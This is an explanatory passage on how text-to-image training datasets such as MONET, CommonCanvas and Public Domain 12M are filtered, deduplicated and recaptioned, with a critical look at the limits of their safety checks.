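| COYO | Common Crawl | 747 million | 18.5 million |
| CommonCatalog | Flickr | 14.6 million | 11.0 million |
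| CC12M | Web pages | 11.0 million | 6.2 million |
| Megalith | Flickr | 9.6 million | 8.0 million |
| Diffusion-Aesthetic-4K | Web pages | 14,000 | 12,800 |
| AI-generated images | Three open-weight models | 14.3 million | 13.8 million |

The largest cut came first and had nothing to do with safety. From LAION and COYO, the team kept only images of at least 512 × 512 pixels with an aesthetic score of 5 or more, which left about 91 million of 2.8 billion. This removed harmful and harmless pictures alike, since a pornographic photograph can be sharp and attractive. The later steps were much smaller:

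| Step | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the sources and removing duplicates within each | 19.7 million | 121.1 million |
| Safety filters | 2.5 million | 118.6 million |
| Removing duplicates across the whole pool | 7.2 million | 111.5 million |
| Removing small images, stock photographs and watermarked images | 7.6 million | 103.8 million |

The team looked for duplicates by comparing web addresses, then perceptual fingerprints, then embeddings from a model trained to recognize copies. The embeddings catch flipped and cropped copies that the fingerprints miss, but they also matched two bar charts that used the same template for unrelated data.

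### Three detectors and one rule

In the first step of the safety stage, the team dropped 1.29 million LAION images that were missing from the "research-safe" version of Re-LAION-5B, which LAION released after Thiel's investigation. Most of the dropped images were probably legal, because LAION had removed far more from that version than the links to known abuse images.

The team then ran three NSFW detectors on the whole pool: Jasper's own, one from the dating app Bumble, and a free one called Falcon. It removed every image that at least one detector flagged, another 1.19 million images.

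This rule, known as taking the union, raises recall because an unsafe image stays in only if every detector misses it. If three detectors have recalls r₁, r₂ and r₃ and miss images independently, their combined recall is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)

If three detectors each catch 80% of unsafe images and err independently, removing every image that any of them flags catches 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. This also increases false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, together they flag about 3%. In a million images with 1,000 unsafe ones, one detector would catch 800 unsafe images and discard about 10,000 harmless ones, while all three would catch 992 and discard about 30,000.

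Real detectors do worse than the formula predicts if they tend to fail on the same images, as Kireev and colleagues found when they combined two programs to detect children. *MONET* gives no recall or false positive rate for any of its detectors, but it describes their mistakes. Bumble's detector flagged many sculptures and paintings that scored just above its cut-off. Many of the images that Falcon rejected were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe. The team accepted these losses to miss fewer unsafe images.

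### A small inspection that found nothing

As a final check, the team took a few known NSFW images, used embeddings to find the 100 most similar images left in the pool, and inspected those. It found nothing harmful and took this as evidence that the filters worked.

The support is weak. If 100 randomly chosen images are all safe, as many as 3% of the pool could still be unsafe (at 95% confidence), or about 3.6 million images. With 1,000 safe images, the limit would be about 360,000. The team looked near known unsafe pictures instead of choosing images at random, which is a better way to find more of the same kind, as Thiel's search of LAION-5B showed. But pictures that resemble obvious pornography are the ones the detectors were most likely to have removed already, and the inspection couldn't reveal an unsafe image that looked unlike all the examples.

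The team acknowledges that "no filtering pipeline can guarantee perfect coverage" and advises developers to check the finished pictures as well.

### What the safety stage left out

The only step the team describes as removing CSAM applies to the LAION images. COYO came from the same web archive, but the team doesn't mention comparing COYO's images with lists of known abuse images. The three detectors would probably catch most such images, since LAION reported very high NSFW scores for nearly all of its matches. The team could also have dropped any COYO link that appears in the old LAION-5B but not in Re-LAION-5B.

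The paper describes no filter for violent or hateful pictures, and none for passports or résumés. The team did not blur faces but published the face positions so that users can blur them or leave those images out.

Unlike LAION, Jasper distributes the image files themselves, so it can delete a picture from its own copy when someone complains, without waiting for the original website to act. However, it plans to delete pictures only from the latest version and keep older versions available so that researchers can repeat experiments. A deleted picture would then remain downloadable from an earlier version.

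The team tested whether cleaning improved a model's pictures, but not whether it made them safer. It trained one model on MONET and an identical one on 103.8 million random pairs from the original sources. The MONET model's pictures were more attractive and followed prompts better. A fully trained model scored 0.74 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, numbers and colors. DALL-E 3 scored 0.67, and Qwen-Image, one of the best models in the comparison, scored 0.87.

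### Captions written by a machine

Most of MONET's scraped images came with alt text, so the team had software write new captions. OpenAI had done the same for DALL-E 3 in 2023. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) gives the example of a photograph of a bathtub with the alt text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". OpenAI's captioning model wrote "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". Another version of the model wrote a paragraph about the lamps, the window and a potted plant.

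OpenAI then trained identical image generators on different captions. Those trained on 95% machine-written captions matched ordinary prompts slightly better than one trained only on the original text, and detailed prompts much better. DALL-E 3 used the same 95% mix. The remaining 5% kept it from reproducing the captioning model's patterns, such as starting every caption with "a".

Replacing the original captions removes slurs, advertisements and the search terms that pornographic sites put in their alt text. But if 95% of training captions are new, one example in 20 still has its original caption, so a developer needs to filter those too. MONET includes the original text for about 82% of its entries, and the paper describes no filter for slurs in that text.

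A pornographic photograph with a new caption is still pornographic, and an accurate caption may help a model learn from it. If the new caption is vague, such as "a woman lying on a bed", the model may learn to draw explicit pictures for that harmless prompt.

Captioning models also make mistakes, and image generators learn them. Betker and colleagues found that their captioning model often made up a species for a plant or bird and was unreliable at describing where objects were. DALL-E 3, which was trained on the model's captions, was unreliable at drawing particular species and at following phrases such as "to the left of".

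Jasper used four captioning models, partly so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. One photograph in MONET was originally captioned "A baby nurses while dad and brother look on." None of the four new captions mentions nursing, and one claims that the whole family is wearing glasses. Overall, human raters still preferred the long captions from two of the models to the original text. Captioning took about 79% of the 175,000 processor hours the team used for the dataset.

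Machine-written captions also protect privacy, because a model that describes only what is visible usually can't give a person's name unless it appears in the picture. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) includes a machine-written caption that copies the words on a plaque, including the name of the man who built a hall in 1777. The same model might copy a name from a badge or a résumé.

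### Openly licensed photographs

Developers can avoid much of the scraped web by using pictures whose owners permit reuse. For *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) collected about 67 million Creative Commons photographs from Flickr, 26 million of which allow commercial use. Their largest model did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2 in human ratings, with less than 3% as many training images as LAION's English set contains.

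These licenses reduce the copyright risk and let a dataset builder store the files instead of links. Only about 31% of the pictures had any text, so they also came with little of the spam found in alt text. The supplement to *CommonCanvas* reports that the most common caption in the original Flickr collection was "OLYMPUS DIGITAL CAMERA", used 184,889 times. *CommonCanvas* therefore used a captioning model, BLIP-2, to write captions. BLIP-2 had learned from LAION-400M, so its captions could reintroduce biases from scraped data.

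Gokaslan and colleagues expected generic captions to keep copyrighted characters out of the model. For example, BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog, so a model wouldn't learn to connect the picture with the name. But *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognizable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader generated by a CommonCanvas model. One likely reason is that a photographer can license a picture of someone in a Spider-Man costume without owning the character. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

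A license also doesn't establish that the people in a photograph agreed to its use. *Large image datasets* (2020) calls mistaking a license for consent the "Creative Commons fallacy" and cites a schoolgirl whose picture appeared in a Virgin Mobile advertisement. A Flickr user can put an open license on a photograph of someone else's child, and a model trained on that photograph learns from the child's face as it would from a scraped copy.

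Harmful images seem to be less common in such collections than in scraped data, but they do occur. GPIC has 100 million training images from Flickr and Wikimedia, and its safety filter removed nearly 390,000 images, about 0.35% of the original pool. MONET's safety stage removed 2.1%, but the two teams used different detectors, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Public-domain images

*Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) began with 38 million images free of copyright restrictions, either because they were in the public domain or because their owners had given up their rights. Most came from museums, libraries and archives, and the rest came from Wikimedia and the nature site iNaturalist. The team waited two weeks before downloading from these two sites, to give their volunteer moderators time to remove bad uploads.

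The team then ran LAION's NSFW classifier, looked for nude photographs that weren't art, and searched both the descriptions and the pictures for matches to a list of ethnic slurs. These checks flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images. Removing duplicates, scanned pages and less attractive pictures left 12.4 million images, which the team gave machine-written captions. Users can report an image, which hides it until someone reviews it. If the reviewer rejects the image, the team substitutes a similar one, so the dataset stays the same size.

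The low rate suggests that choosing a moderated source can keep out much of the content a filter would otherwise have to remove. The main drawback is that such collections have too many old and Western pictures, and Meyer and colleagues expect that offensive images reflecting those biases are "very likely to persist". A museum may have good reasons to preserve a racist cartoon from 1900, but a model trains on the cartoon without the museum's explanation. The dataset is also smaller than MONET, with 12.4 million images, about an eighth as many.

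### Licensed stock photographs

Stock-photo agencies have contracts with their contributors and check their uploads. Adobe says it trained the first commercial version of its image generator, Firefly, on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed pictures and works whose copyright had expired. Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reports that Adobe Stock had hundreds of millions of images, though it is unclear how many Adobe used.

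This avoids most of the private documents and family snapshots that scraping collects, and gives contributors a contract and a bonus payment. Some artists still felt pressured into letting their work be used, according to the Tom's Guide article *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training its 'ethical AI'*.

Scraped data still influenced Firefly indirectly. About 5% of its training images were AI-generated pictures that contributors had uploaded to Adobe Stock. Some came from Midjourney, which Buschek and Thorp report was trained partly on LAION-5B. Adobe replied that all the AI-generated images had passed a "rigorous moderation process". Moderators can reject explicit pictures, but they can't tell from a harmless picture what data its generator was trained on.

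### AI-generated images

About 13% of MONET's images are AI-generated. To make them, the team took captions from its own dataset and prompts from a public collection, and used a language model to expand them and remove unsafe content. The team then generated images from the resulting prompts with three models and ran its NSFW and watermark detectors on the results.

The generated images didn't require photographing real people, and the team could choose what they showed. But each generator learned from an earlier dataset, so that dataset's biases and mistakes carry over, and the generator may occasionally copy one of its training images. Friedrich and colleagues found that removing unsafe images doesn't guarantee a safe model.

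AI-generated images also can't yet replace real ones entirely. In a smaller experiment, Jasper's researchers trained six models with different shares of AI-generated pictures. When the share was 75% or less, the models' FID scores (lower is better) stayed between 7.2 and 8.3. At 100%, the score rose to 15.0, and the model's pictures became less varied.
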